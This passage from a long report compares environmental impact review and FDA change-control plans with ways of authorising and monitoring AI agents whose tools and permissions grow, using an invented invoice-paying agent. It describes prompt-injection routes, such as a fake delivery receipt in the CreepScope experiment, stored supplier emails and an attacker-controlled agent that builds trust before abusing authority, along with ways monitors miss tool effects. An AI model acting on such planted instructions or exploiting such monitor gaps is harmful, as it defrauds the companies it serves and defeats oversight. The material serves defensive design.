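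The FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the specific changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. The explanation of how changes will be made is called the modification protocol, and in the 2024 edition it covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The manufacturer should also link each planned change to the part of the protocol that applies to it, which makes it harder to include a change that nobody knows how to test.

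In an invented example, the manufacturer of a heart monitor wants to retrain its software once a year to reduce false alarms. In the protocol, it promises to test each new version on 5,000 recordings that it did not use for training. It will release the new version only if the software detects at least as many dangerous rhythms as the cleared version and sounds the alarm within two seconds. In the impact assessment, it considers the risk that software trained to raise fewer false alarms will also miss more emergencies, and explains how the test would reveal this.

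A version that passes can go straight to hospitals. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), the manufacturer needs to make a new submission to the FDA if the version fails or if a change, such as monitoring newborn babies, isn't in the plan. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* says that public documents about the device should summarise the planned changes, the test methods and the criteria for passing. A company could likewise show an agent's plan to the finance and security staff, who would then know what to expect and might notice omissions.

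Changes to a heart monitor are easier to approve in advance than changes to an agent. The manufacturer can measure the monitor's performance by counting missed emergencies and false alarms, and retraining doesn't let the monitor do anything new. The most important changes to an agent often involve new tools and permissions, which may have no performance score.

### Authorising an agent that keeps changing

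Zhang and Zhang point out that a user authorises an agent in a particular state, with a certain model, memory and set of tools, but the authorisation stays in force when the agent later changes. In one of their examples, a user allows a coding agent to diagnose a failed test. The agent then replaces a local testing routine with one that uses the network, so the authorisation now applies to a version of the agent that the user never considered.

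Zhang and Zhang propose fixing two limits when the user gives the authorisation. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that can occur without suspending the authorisation. Any other kind of change suspends it before the agent's next significant action, even if that action would be harmless. The effect ceiling is the full set of effects that the agent may ever cause under this authorisation, each with a type and a target, such as updating one named file. Nothing the agent does can raise the ceiling, and only the user can replace it.

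An agent can cross one limit without crossing the other. A company might switch to a model from a supplier the user never approved, while leaving every permission as it was. Or the envelope might allow new tools in general, but one particular tool could cause an effect above the ceiling.

Below the ceiling, the agent's active authority can rise and fall. A reduction needs no justification. An increase requires whatever evidence the user specified at the start, such as a test result. In both cases the system applies the same rule, in which B is the ceiling:

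active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means that only effects found in both sets are kept. Suppose the invoice agent's ceiling, B, contains reading invoice mail, reading supplier records, drafting payments, and paying up to €500 to an account that a person has checked. At first, only reading invoice mail and drafting payments are active. In month 2 the company proposes activating all four, which it can do after suitable tests. In month 6 the manager proposes adding permission to edit bank details. The rule removes that permission because it isn't in B, however well the agent has performed.

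Zhang and Zhang then prove that changes to the agent can't take its effects above the ceiling. The proof relies on a monitor, which is software outside the agent that checks each action before it happens. For an action *a*, let Req(*a*) be the effects that the monitor has verified as requested, Eff(*a*) the effects that really follow, and P the active authority. The monitor allows the action only if Req(*a*) lies within P, and the rule above keeps P within B. If the real effects never go beyond the requested ones, then:

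Eff(*a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ P ⊆ B

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The chain holds for every action, so it holds for any number of actions and any number of changes in between.

Most of the difficulty is in meeting the assumptions. Every significant effect must pass through the monitor, and the agent must be unable to alter the monitor. Any authority the agent passes to a helper must stay within a limit the user approved. The hardest assumption to meet is that the monitor can predict every effect of an action.

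Zhang and Zhang describe a case in which someone adds a network tool to a coding agent, but the monitor isn't updated. The agent asks to run a test, which is allowed, but the test program now sends its results to an outside server. The monitor has applied its rules correctly to an outdated description of the agent, and the same thing can happen again on every run. The invoice agent could have this problem if a software company updated the payment tool so that it also copied bank details from each invoice into the supplier's record. By approving a payment, the monitor would also let the tool change that record.

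Zhang and Zhang sort changes into six overlapping classes to help people decide what a monitor should watch. The table adds an example of each class from the invoice agent.

| Class of change | Invoice agent | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| What controls the agent's behaviour | A stronger model (step 6) | Test it again |
| Tools and access | Editing supplier records (step 5) | Work out its authority again, then reduce it or ask for a new grant |
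| Delegation | Helper agents (step 7) | Give each helper only what its own task needs |
| Stage of the task | Moving from drafting payments to sending them (step 2) | Require explicit permission to move on |
| Trusted content | Saving a supplier's email as a standing instruction | Record where it came from and check before serious actions |
| Enforcement | Loosening the payment system's own checks | Stop until someone with higher authority approves |

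The fifth class is easy to overlook because nobody at the company changes anything. If the agent can store notes for later use, a sentence in one email from a supplier might affect how it handles every future invoice from that supplier. A policy limited to new tools and models would not cover this.

### What the ceiling does not settle

The theorem limits the agent's effects but doesn't show that they serve the user. If the invoice agent paid a false €400 invoice in a real supplier's name, the payment would go to a checked account and stay below the ceiling, even though the company owed nothing.

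It also treats effects one at a time, so a ceiling that permitted steps 1 and 4 could still allow the leak of bank details that the two steps made possible. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge this and say that confidentiality needs separate controls on where information goes. They describe a related difficulty, "compositional drift", as the main open problem in their model. It occurs when individually permitted changes combine to make an unintended effect possible.

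The protection depends largely on how people word the ceiling. If the reviewers had described the payments simply as "up to €500" and had also included "edit supplier records", the agent could have carried out the whole bank-details fraud below the ceiling, and the theorem would still have been true. The earlier version prevented this with the words "to an account that a person has checked", a condition that the mathematics can enforce but that someone has to think of.

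Many companies give an agent more authority as it proves itself, but most of the evidence, such as successful tests and a low error rate, comes from the agent's own activity. An agent that an attacker controls could produce good results too, and then use the authority it gained. Under Zhang and Zhang's treatment of evidence, the user's only guarantee in that case is the ceiling on the agent's authority. A limit below that ceiling holds only if the last increases depend on something the agent can't produce itself, such as a person's signature or an independent evaluation.

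The first reviewers of the invoice agent should therefore judge the ceiling as if the agent already had all the authority it allows. Starting with small permissions still reduces the harm from ordinary mistakes, but reviewers shouldn't rely on it to limit the harm from an attack. The agent's authority will also tend to rise to the ceiling and stay there, because the evidence that justified each increase remains. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission the agent hasn't used for some time, which would partly address the earlier concern that nobody takes permissions back.

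This work is theoretical so far. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often authorisations go stale in real products or how often the scheme would interrupt useful work.

### Two other proposals from 2026

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, also keeps an agent's authority below a ceiling that the person in charge declares, but makes that authority depend on evidence that still applies to current conditions. For example, a trading agent might earn the right to trade without approval through tests in calm markets. If prices start to swing wildly, those tests no longer support that right, and the agent may have to ask for approval again even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

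Shajari's design also covers actions already waiting in a queue. It numbers each state of the agent's authority. If an order joins the queue under number 41 and the authority shrinks before anyone submits the order, the number becomes 42 and the system rejects it. For the invoice agent, this would stop a payment approved in the afternoon from going out at night if the finance staff had reported a fraud in between. Shajari tested the design only in a simulated trading system, so there is no evidence yet on how it works for payments or in any other field.

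*Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) discusses agents that turn repeated tasks into fixed scripts. Before the agents start doing this, people decide which kinds of task may use scripts, how much work the scripts may handle without review, and which tests they must pass. A person then approves each new script after seeing how it differs from the old method. This resembles tiering in environmental law, where a general decision is followed by a short, specific one.

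In the experiments, a guard program decided whether the script covered each request. It wrongly accepted 2.6 per cent of requests that were merely worded differently, but 26 per cent of those close to the approved boundary. A check on the sequence of actions missed 11 of 13 such errors. That check records which tools the agent used but not the values it entered, so a payment to the wrong account would look the same as a payment to the right one. Tests of the invoice agent therefore need to check the account number as well as the list of steps.

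Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, also monitor the reviewers. If a reviewer approves within seconds, never opens the evidence and rejects nothing for three months, the system stops automatically letting new scripts through its early tests. The clerk in the invoice example would probably have triggered this response before step 2.

### A short plan for the invoice agent

The company could have written a plan like the following at the first review. It uses the earlier cap of €25,000 a day.

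| Planned change | Test before it takes effect | Where the approval stops |
|---|---|---|
| Read supplier records | IT staff confirm that the agent's login cannot edit them | Any permission to edit |
| Pay without approval, up to €500 and later €2,000 | Finance staff mix 50 false invoices with real ones, and the agent pays none of the false ones | €25,000 a day in total, or any account that no person has checked |
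| Email suppliers | Test messages show that mail goes only to addresses already on file | Any new address, or any other supplier's details |
| Change the model | The original tests again, with forged letters added | Any failed test |

Any other change would need a new review. The approval would last a year, or end sooner if circumstances changed, for example because another department's agent gained access to the same records. The manager would record each change and its test results, as a device manufacturer does. If the supplier replaced the model without warning, the agent would go back to drafting payments until the new model passed the tests.

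Under this plan, steps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 could go ahead after their tests. The daily cap would limit step 3. Steps 5 and 7 aren't in the plan, so each would need a new review. The company would therefore carry out two new reviews in nine months, compared with none under its actual policy and seven if it had reviewed every change.

The plan would block step 5 even if nobody had thought of the fraud, because it doesn't mention editing bank details. This is its main advantage over a list of forbidden combinations, which works only if someone has foreseen the dangerous one. The reviewers might then let the agent suggest a change to a supplier's record and have a person confirm it by telephone.

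The test with false invoices also produces better evidence than the clerk's approvals did. It includes cases that may never come up in ordinary work, and the finance staff choose them rather than the agent. It still isn't conclusive, because 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent, by the rule of thumb used earlier, and a real fraudster may write a more convincing letter. The daily cap and the rule about checked accounts therefore have to hold even if the agent is fooled.

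### When a plan is too broad

A less careful company might have listed "keep supplier records up to date" as a planned change and tested only whether the agent copied details accurately. The agent would pass, step 5 would go ahead, and the manager could point to an approved plan. The fraud would be harder to prevent than under the old policy, because people tend to trust something that has been reviewed.

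Some environmental statements covering a whole programme have been too general. According to the Duke note, two courts in the 1970s found a programme statement on herbicides in national forests inadequate because it did not discuss particular sites or local conditions. A general statement can also fail to alert people who live near one of the projects that they should comment. Making the statement longer doesn't solve the problem. The one for the breeder reactor programme ran to 4,300 pages, and few people outside the Commission can have read it all.

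Teams have a reason to request more permissions than they need. If reviews happen once a year, a sensible manager will request every permission that might be useful before the next one. In the extreme case, the ceiling includes everything the agent could do, so the containment theorem still holds but provides no protection.

Reviewers can reduce this temptation by judging the ceiling as if it were already in force, because each extra permission then makes the first review harder to pass. A manager who wants permission to edit bank details "in case we need it later" would have to explain at that review how the company would prevent fraud. It also helps to tie each change to a test, as the FDA does. If a team can't describe how it would test a change, it doesn't yet know enough about the change to ask for approval. "Become more autonomous over time" would fail for that reason, but "raise the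 limit to €2,000 after the agent has paid none of 50 false invoices" would not.

Plans can also be too narrow. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a rule that cancels an authorisation after any change to the agent. The rule would catch every harmful change, but it would also reject many harmless updates. The manager would soon be sending requests every week, and the reviewers would start approving them as routinely as the clerk approved €40 bills. If nearly every request to go beyond the plan turns out to be harmless, the company should widen the plan at the next review, with a test for each addition.

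## When no reviewer has authority over the whole

Approving a plan in advance works only if someone has the authority to approve all of it. Often nobody does, because several bodies each control one part and review only that part. American courts have allowed this kind of partial review for pipelines and railways, and the law has allowed more of it since 2025. Control over an AI agent is also divided among the model's developer, the makers of its tools, the company that deploys it and its users. Only the company deploying the invoice agent can see all seven steps, and its policy doesn't assign anyone to look at them all.

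### Federal permits for a twentieth of a pipeline

In 2013 the energy company Enbridge began building Flanagan South, a 593-mile oil pipeline from Illinois to Oklahoma. The United States has no general federal permit for oil pipelines that stay within its borders, so Enbridge mostly negotiated with about 1,700 private landowners. It needed federal approval only for certain stretches.

| Federal approval | Length of pipeline covered |
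|---|---|
| Army Corps of Engineers: two pieces of federal land | 1.3 miles |
| Bureau of Indian Affairs: 34 tracts of Indian land | 12.3 miles |
| Army Corps of Engineers: 1,950 water crossings | 13.7 miles |

Together these came to about 27 miles, or under 5 per cent of the route. The two agencies assessed the land crossings in three separate studies, and the Corps relied on an earlier nationwide review for the water crossings. Neither assessed the pipeline as a whole under NEPA. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that an agency should have done so, because Enbridge could not complete the pipeline without the federal approvals.

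The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Sierra Club v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2015). Judge Pillard, writing for the court, agreed that the pipeline was undoubtedly a single project, like the gas pipeline in *Delaware Riverkeeper* a year earlier. But the gas pipeline, unlike this one, had needed federal approval along its whole length. The rule on connected actions stopped the government from splitting up the review of its own decisions, but did not extend that review to private construction. The court left open whether the agencies should have reviewed their own 27 miles together, because the Sierra Club had asked only for a review of the entire pipeline.

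One agency, the Fish and Wildlife Service, did study the whole route for effects on endangered species. It found that the pipeline would probably kill or harm some Indiana bats and American burying beetles without threatening the survival of either species. Both the Service and Enbridge wanted the resulting protective conditions to cover the entire pipeline. The Corps refused to enforce them beyond its own water crossings, and the Service could not impose them itself because its role in this process was only advisory.

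Flanagan South was not unusual. The Corps estimated that companies had built 180 oil pipelines, mainly on private land, without anyone analysing the environmental effects of the whole.

### A railway for oil

In 2020 seven counties in Utah asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, for permission to build an 88-mile line. It would connect the Uinta Basin to the national network, so oil producers there would no longer have to truck their oil over mountain passes. The board published an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices, which covered the railway's own effects in detail, such as damage to wetlands. The board noted that the line could lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but it did not fully analyse those effects. It approved the railway in December 2021. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the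 approval in 2023 because it found that the effects of the drilling and refining were foreseeable.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 29 May 2025. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, but only five joined the main opinion. Justice Kavanaugh (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. NEPA requires an agency to study the effects of the "proposed action", which means the project it has been asked to approve.
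2. When harm comes from a separate project, that project breaks the chain of causation. This is true even if the agency can foresee the separate project, and even if nobody would build it without the first one.
3. An agency is not a legal cause of harm that it has no power to prevent.
4. Deciding how far a review should reach is mostly a judgement about facts, so courts should accept any reasonable line that the agency draws.

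The board therefore did not have to study the oil wells or the refineries. Under the ruling, an agency may still have to study distant harm that the project itself causes, such as when soil from a railway embankment washes into a river and kills fish many miles away. But if a new highway leads someone to build houses beside it, the agency can leave out the effects of the houses.

Kavanaugh allowed a possible exception for projects that are "interrelated and close in time and place", such as a housing development built next to a ski resort at the same time. The agency then has to decide whether the two are one project within its authority. A court should accept the agency's judgment if it is reasonable, even if the court would have decided differently. A mistake would not necessarily cancel the approval, unless there was reason to think a fuller study might have changed the agency's decision.

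He argued on practical grounds that aggressive judges had made agencies so afraid of lawsuits that they wrote ever longer statements, which delayed wind farms and public transport as well as oil projects. Construction of the Utah line had not begun three and a half years after the board approved it. Xuereb (2026), in *The Price of Speed*, criticises the recent weakening of NEPA but accepts that it grew partly out of good-faith calls to build housing and public transport faster.

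### Objections to each premise

Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, gives the fullest criticism of the ruling. To interpret "proposed action", he cites the statute's stated purposes, which include preventing long-range damage to the environment. Such damage often comes from many actions together. The 1978 regulations also counted other actions "regardless of what agency" or person took them. These are good reasons to think Congress cared about accumulated harm, but they are weaker evidence of what each statement must contain, because the President's environmental council wrote the regulations and the statute's own list of contents refers to the proposed action.

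The claim that a separate project breaks the chain of causation looks weakest on the facts of this case. Oil was the main reason for the railway. The board estimated that the extra oil could produce between 0.04 and 0.1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, the higher figure being about as much as Sweden emits. It also approved the line partly for its economic benefits, many of which presumably depended on carrying oil. In *Thomas v. Peterson*, a court refused to let the Forest Service count timber as a benefit of a road while leaving the logging out of its assessment. But the Forest Service controlled both the road and the timber sales, while the board had no authority over oil wells.

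That difference is why the premise about power matters most. Paterson objects that NEPA exists to inform the public as well as guide the agency, so people should learn about a foreseeable harm even if the agency can't stop it. He relies on a 1989 case about a ski resort, in which the Supreme Court required the Forest Service to discuss ways to reduce harm, though it could not force the resort's operator to adopt them. The two rulings are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because the harm in the 1989 case came from the resort that the Forest Service was being asked to permit. But his general point is sound, since a county downstream can use a forecast of more drilling no matter who publishes it.

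The other three justices relied only on the premise about power. Justice Sotomayor explained that railways must carry any cargo on reasonable request and that the law strongly favours approving new lines. The board therefore could not have rejected the railway because of what oil companies would do, or limited how much oil it carried. NEPA requires an agency to study an effect only if it could act on the result. She added that the greater an agency's authority to prevent a harm, the greater its duty to study it. Under her reasoning, an agency with broad powers might still have to examine a separate project, which the majority's argument about causation might not require.

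Paterson also doubts that the line between projects is a matter of fact. An agency has to interpret the statute that gives it authority before it can say that an oil well is outside that authority, and in 2024 the Supreme Court had told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Sotomayor's concurrence supports him, because she analyzed the board's statute herself rather than simply accepting the board's view.

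Paterson calls the likely result "jurisdictional segmentation". The project stays whole, but each agency's review leaves out whatever another body regulates. His main example is Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline from Canada that needed a permit from the State Department to cross the border. In 2014 the department estimated that producing, refining and burning the oil would release at least 147 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. It regulated none of those activities, so under the 2025 ruling it would have been allowed to report only the emissions from building the pipeline and pumping the oil. An agency may still choose to study the rest, but courts can no longer make it do so.

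This kind of segmentation can happen without anyone deceiving anyone. Even if each agency describes its own powers accurately, the combined harm will be missing from every report.

### American law in December 2026

The Council on Environmental Quality repealed its NEPA regulations effective April 2025 and made the repeal final in January 2026, so each agency now follows its own procedures. According to Paterson, the council also told agencies that "cumulative effects" does not appear in the relevant part of the statute.

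In September 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that the Supreme Court's railway ruling had overridden a D.C. Circuit precedent requiring the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to estimate the emissions from burning the gas a pipeline would carry. The commission has since cut back its review of cumulative effects. *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) reports that the commission cited the railway ruling and earlier changes to the regulations. Agencies also won all four segmentation cases in the 2025 litigation record. Four cases are too few to prove a trend, but one would expect this result when courts have to accept any reasonable line an agency draws.

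The question in a case about a hazardous-waste permit on Guam, argued on 7 October 2026, is whether an agency must do an environmental review when it renews a permit. If renewals are exempt, an activity could continue for decades without anyone looking again at what has grown up around it. An agent's permissions could escape review in the same way if the company renewed them automatically each year.

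Congress has now changed the statute. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December, and CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* calls it the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permits in decades. The Senate vote was 62 to 33, according to Johansson's *Senate Permitting Bill* (2026), and the House vote was 249 to 176. EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) reports that the act sets deadlines of one and two years for environmental reviews.

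Two descriptions of the bill from before it passed suggest how it would change the way agencies count separate projects. *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* (Waters, 2026) says that under the version introduced in September, agencies would consider only effects with a reasonably close causal link to the immediate project, and would exclude those of separate existing or future projects. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026), a critical memo from October, says that the bill would write the Supreme Court's deference to agencies into the statute. A court could send an inadequate review back to the agency, but the permit would stay in force while the agency corrected it. If the final law includes that provision, builders could continue work even after a group proved that the agency had split a project.

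Bookbinder expects agencies to put as little effort as possible into reviews under such a rule. He concedes that judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits, because an agency that redoes its review usually reaches the same decision. The environmental lawyer Dan Farber, unlike the bill's supporters, saw little need for more reform. He wrote in *What's Left of NEPA?* (2026) that NEPA had already been "dramatically weakened" in three years.

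### How control over an agent is divided

The table shows which of the invoice agent's seven steps each party would normally know about.

| Party | What it controls | Steps it would normally know about |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves and when old versions retire | Step 6, but only as a release to all its customers |
| Makers of the email, records and payment software | What each tool can do and which checks it makes | At most the settings in their own product, such as the payment limit |
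| The company | The agent's tools, permissions and hours | All seven, if someone collects the information |
| The clerk | Individual approvals | Steps 2 and 3, because there are fewer payments to approve |

It makes sense that the model developer doesn't review the other six steps. It can't set a customer's payment limits, and if it had to assess every customer's permissions, it would produce reports it couldn't act on. This is Sotomayor's reasoning, and it works well here. The developer can still train the model to treat emails about new bank details as suspect, and publish how often forged ones fool it.

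The maker of the records software sees less but can do more to prevent the fraud. It could design the software to hold every change of bank details until a person confirms it. That would block the fraud at step 5, even though the maker knew nothing about the unapproved payments. A party that controls only a small part of the pathway can sometimes prevent the whole harm, if that part includes a step the harm depends on.

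The most important division of authority may be inside the company. Suppose the finance department controls payments and the purchasing department controls supplier records. Finance lets the agent make small payments without approval because the agent can't change where the money goes. Four months later, purchasing lets the agent edit the supplier records because keeping them accurate is purchasing's job. Purchasing could defend itself with the Supreme Court's reasoning that payments are a separate project over which it has no power. That would be true, but the agent could now change where a small payment goes and send it without approval, which makes the fraud possible.

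The defence fails for the company as a whole, however, because its management can overrule both departments, whereas the Surface Transportation Board could not have closed an oil well. The two permissions also affect the same payments and are only four months apart, so they resemble the ski resort and the houses next door more than the railway and the distant refineries. Even the Court's deferential standard requires a decision to be "reasonable and reasonably explained". The manager justified step 5 by saying that the agent already read the same records, which has nothing to do with payments.

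Some risks span two organizations, and no reviewer has authority over both. For example, the company might try to prevent the fraud by having its agent email the supplier to confirm any change of bank details. But the supplier might use its own agent to answer routine emails, and a fraudster could already have tricked that agent into confirming the false account. Neither company can inspect the other's agent, so the invoice company can only decide how much to rely on the supplier's answer.

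### Who could see all seven steps

Since autumn 2026, outside assessors have worked inside two leading AI developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

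OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors may be able to examine the stronger model that replaces the old one at step 6, and could report that it tends to obey instructions hidden in emails. That would help the company with the invoice agent. But even an assessor with complete access to Anthropic or OpenAI would know no more about a customer's tools and permissions than the developer does, and could miss the other six steps.

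The assessors could see much more of the agents a developer runs for itself. When a developer uses its own model to write code or do research, it is also the deploying company and the user, and it probably makes many of the tools. One organisation then has authority over almost everything, and an assessor with an employee's access could compare what an agent can do now with what it could do six months ago. Whether the assessors do this depends on what they choose to study and, at OpenAI, on the agreed scope.

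Another kind of outsider is the external auditor promised under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

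Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place. It is too early to say how much the auditors will see or what they will be able to publish. An audit of internal controls could suit the problem well, because an auditor can ask who approved each change and whether anyone reviewed the changes together. But the auditors will examine only those six companies, and a business that buys a model from one of them has made no commitment to be audited.

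That leaves the deploying company, which could keep a register of its agents. For each agent, the register would list the model, the tools, the permissions, the hours it runs and the payments it can make without approval, with the date of every change. The company itself decides six of the steps, so it could record them as they happen. Step 6 is harder to record if a supplier replaces the model automatically, and the register would soon be wrong unless it took the version number from the running system. The purchasing department's agent would have to be in the register too, since it can change the same supplier records.

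A register would still miss changes that nobody at the company decides on, such as when a clerk stops reading the drafts or an update lets the payment software do more.

People outside the company would probably never see the register. The company has a legitimate reason to keep it private, since a fraudster could use it to find which agents can send money. The company could still tell suppliers only the facts that affect them, such as whether a person checks each change of bank details.

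The person who keeps the register also needs the power to stop a change. Otherwise they would be in the same position as the Fish and Wildlife Service, which examined all 593 miles of Flanagan South but could not make its conditions apply to most of them.

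## A review rule for growing agents and the objections to it

A company could combine the baseline, the cap, the register and the other devices described above into one rule for its agents. The version below is illustrative. No law requires it, and nobody has tried it. For the invoice agent, it would have required four full reviews in nine months, compared with none under the company's actual policy and seven if the company had reviewed every change. The most serious objection is that reviewers might approve everything, which no choice of trigger can prevent.

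Researchers have noticed the gap that such a rule would fill. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, and identified limiting the combined effect of separately permitted actions as one of two main unsolved problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent get more access only through explicit authorisation, and not inherit it from broad permissions granted at deployment.

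### Eight parts of one rule

The amounts and periods in the table are invented. The €25,000 and two-hour limits are the ones used earlier.

| Part | What the company would require |
|---|---|
| Register | Staff log every change to an agent's model, tools, permissions, hours or approval steps before it takes effect |
| Baseline | Reviewers compare the agent with the version in its last full review |
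| Listed combinations | A full review before an agent can both choose which account receives money and pay without approval, or both read suppliers' confidential data and write to outsiders |
| Running total | A full review before agents can pay out more than €25,000 a day without approval, or work more than two hours a day with nobody present |
| Look-back window | The finance director decides if the daily amount would rise by more than €200,000 within two years, counting rises that earlier reviews accepted |
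| Ban on splitting | Powers divided among requests, departments or agents count together if they affect the same payments or data, whatever anyone intended |
| Periodic review | A full review at least every six months, even if nothing has triggered one |
| Automatic withdrawal | A power stops working if it isn't in the register, if its review is overdue, or if the agent's current model hasn't passed the original tests |

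When reviewers accept a change above a limit, they set a new limit, so a team could still win a modest rise every few months. The look-back window makes that harder, but it applies only to amounts of money. The listed combinations have no time limit, because an agent can use a three-year-old permission as easily as a new one.

The ban on splitting matters most when the parts belong to different agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a task that allows one purchase. Two agents with an allowance of one each can buy two items without either exceeding its allowance. A shared record in which the first agent reserves the purchase prevents this. This is another reason to apply the €25,000 limit to the whole payment system.

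### The invoice agent under the rule

| Step | Month | What triggers a response | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read supplier records | 1 | Nothing | Log entry |
| 2. Pay up to €500 unapproved | 2 | Nothing, since the daily maximum is €20,000 | Log entry |
| 3. Raise the limit to €2,000 | 4 | Running total, at €80,000 a day | Full review |
| 4. Email suppliers | 5 | Listed combination with step 1 | Full review |
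| 5. Edit supplier records | 6 | Listed combination with step 2 | Full review |
| 6. Use a stronger model | 8 | Automatic withdrawal | Back to drafting payments until the model passes the tests |
| 7. Run overnight with helper agents | 9 | Running total, at 16 hours and €240,000 a day, and the look-back window | Full review, with the finance director deciding |

At step 7, who decides depends on the look-back window. The daily maximum would have risen by €160,000 since the review in month 4, which the usual reviewers can accept, but by €240,000 over two years, which is more than they have the power to accept.

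The manager could have saved one review by asking for steps 4 and 5 together in month 5. If the first reviewers had approved some changes in advance, as in the short plan described earlier, the company would have needed only two reviews. That would have required a longer first review and someone to think ahead.

The order and timing of the changes make little difference, as with the earlier cap on payments to unchecked accounts. If the purchasing department's agent had received permission to edit bank details, the ban on splitting would have required the same review as at step 5.

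Periodic review never comes due in these nine months because other reviews keep happening first. It is meant to catch changes that nobody logs, such as a clerk who has stopped reading the drafts.

The result at step 2 is the hardest to defend, because the agent starts spending money without a person's approval and the rule requires only a log entry. A lower cap would catch this step, but it would also send more harmless changes to review.

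### Taking powers away automatically

Automatic withdrawal has some experimental support. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a simulated mail job: read a message, draft a reply, send it after someone approved it, and archive the exchange. After the agent sent the reply, it received a fake delivery receipt containing a request to send a second message to an outsider. Three of the schemes compared left the sending permission in place, and the agent sent the second message in all nine runs. Under a fourth scheme, each permission expired as soon as its step was over, and the message did not go out in any of three runs. The agent finished the required work in all 24 runs of the experiment, including those without the fake receipt.

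The experiment used one small model and one job. The software also had exact information in advance about which permission each step needed, whereas a real company would have to guess. *CreepScope* therefore shows that expiry can contain this kind of attack, but not that a company could set the expiry times correctly.

The rule needs less precision because it withdraws powers only when a review or test is missing, but the agent still needs a safe state to return to. If the invoice agent simply stopped, suppliers would go unpaid and the manager would soon demand an exception. If it goes back to producing drafts, work continues, provided the clerk still has time to approve them. Weber and Taneja let their system reduce an agent's autonomy without anyone's authorisation, which is sensible because a mistaken reduction delays work, while a mistaken expansion can lose money that nobody can recover.

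### Where an agent differs from a dam

A company can learn from trials that would be impossible in dam construction, because a manager can withdraw an agent's permission in minutes, while a dam is hard to remove. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests giving an agent limited access to explore a task and having it ask a person for more only if it can't find a plan that works within that access.

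Payments and leaked data are more like the dam, because withdrawing the permission doesn't bring them back. The company can let the agent read a new set of records for a week and then decide, as long as the agent can't send them anywhere. It can't sensibly test step 5 by letting the agent edit real bank details and waiting to see whether a fraudster takes advantage. When nobody can undo the effects, the review has to come before the permission is granted, as it does in environmental law.

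Speed is a larger difference. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the median full statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years. If the company had begun a study that long on the day it first reviewed the invoice agent, the study would have ended about 17 months after step 7. Reviews of agents have to finish within days. Reviewers also can't expect to list every tool in advance. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A list of effects, such as paying money or sending data out, stays useful longer than a list of products.

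A company can also log every change to an agent, which is rarely possible for a river. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) uses environmental impact statements as a model for documenting AI but argues that the documents should be updated as the system changes. A register could do much of this updating automatically.

In America, the threat of a lawsuit gives agencies a reason to take their studies seriously, and a judge can stop a project. The company has no neighbours who can sue it over a bad review, but it can replace part of that legal check with software. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where a rejected change can still go ahead, from an effective gate, where the decision controls what the system can do next. If the permission system blocks step 5 until the reviewer approves it, the manager can't ignore a refusal.

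Finding someone to object is harder. The suppliers don't know about the change. The finance and security staff work for the same company and may also want the backlog cleared.

NEPA also requires agencies only to study the effects of their actions. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* (Thomas, Howe and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's 1989 summary that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." A company that copied this approach could discover the bank-details fraud, report it accurately and allow step 5 anyway. The illustrative rule has the same weakness, because its listed combinations trigger a review but don't decide the result. The company could add the earlier cap of €0 on unapproved payments to unchecked accounts and forbid reviewers to raise it.

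For some risks, a comparison with employees works better than one with dams. Shajari points out that companies can trust staff with wide powers partly because of supervision, professional duties and the fear of losing a job. An agent has no career to protect, but a company can build some of its staff controls into software. One is the separation of duties, under which no one person controls every part of a risky transaction. An accountant would recognise the first listed combination as an ordinary breach of that principle, so the company hardly needs environmental law to identify it. However, the principle doesn't cover how to add up a series of rising limits.

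### What environmental reviews cost

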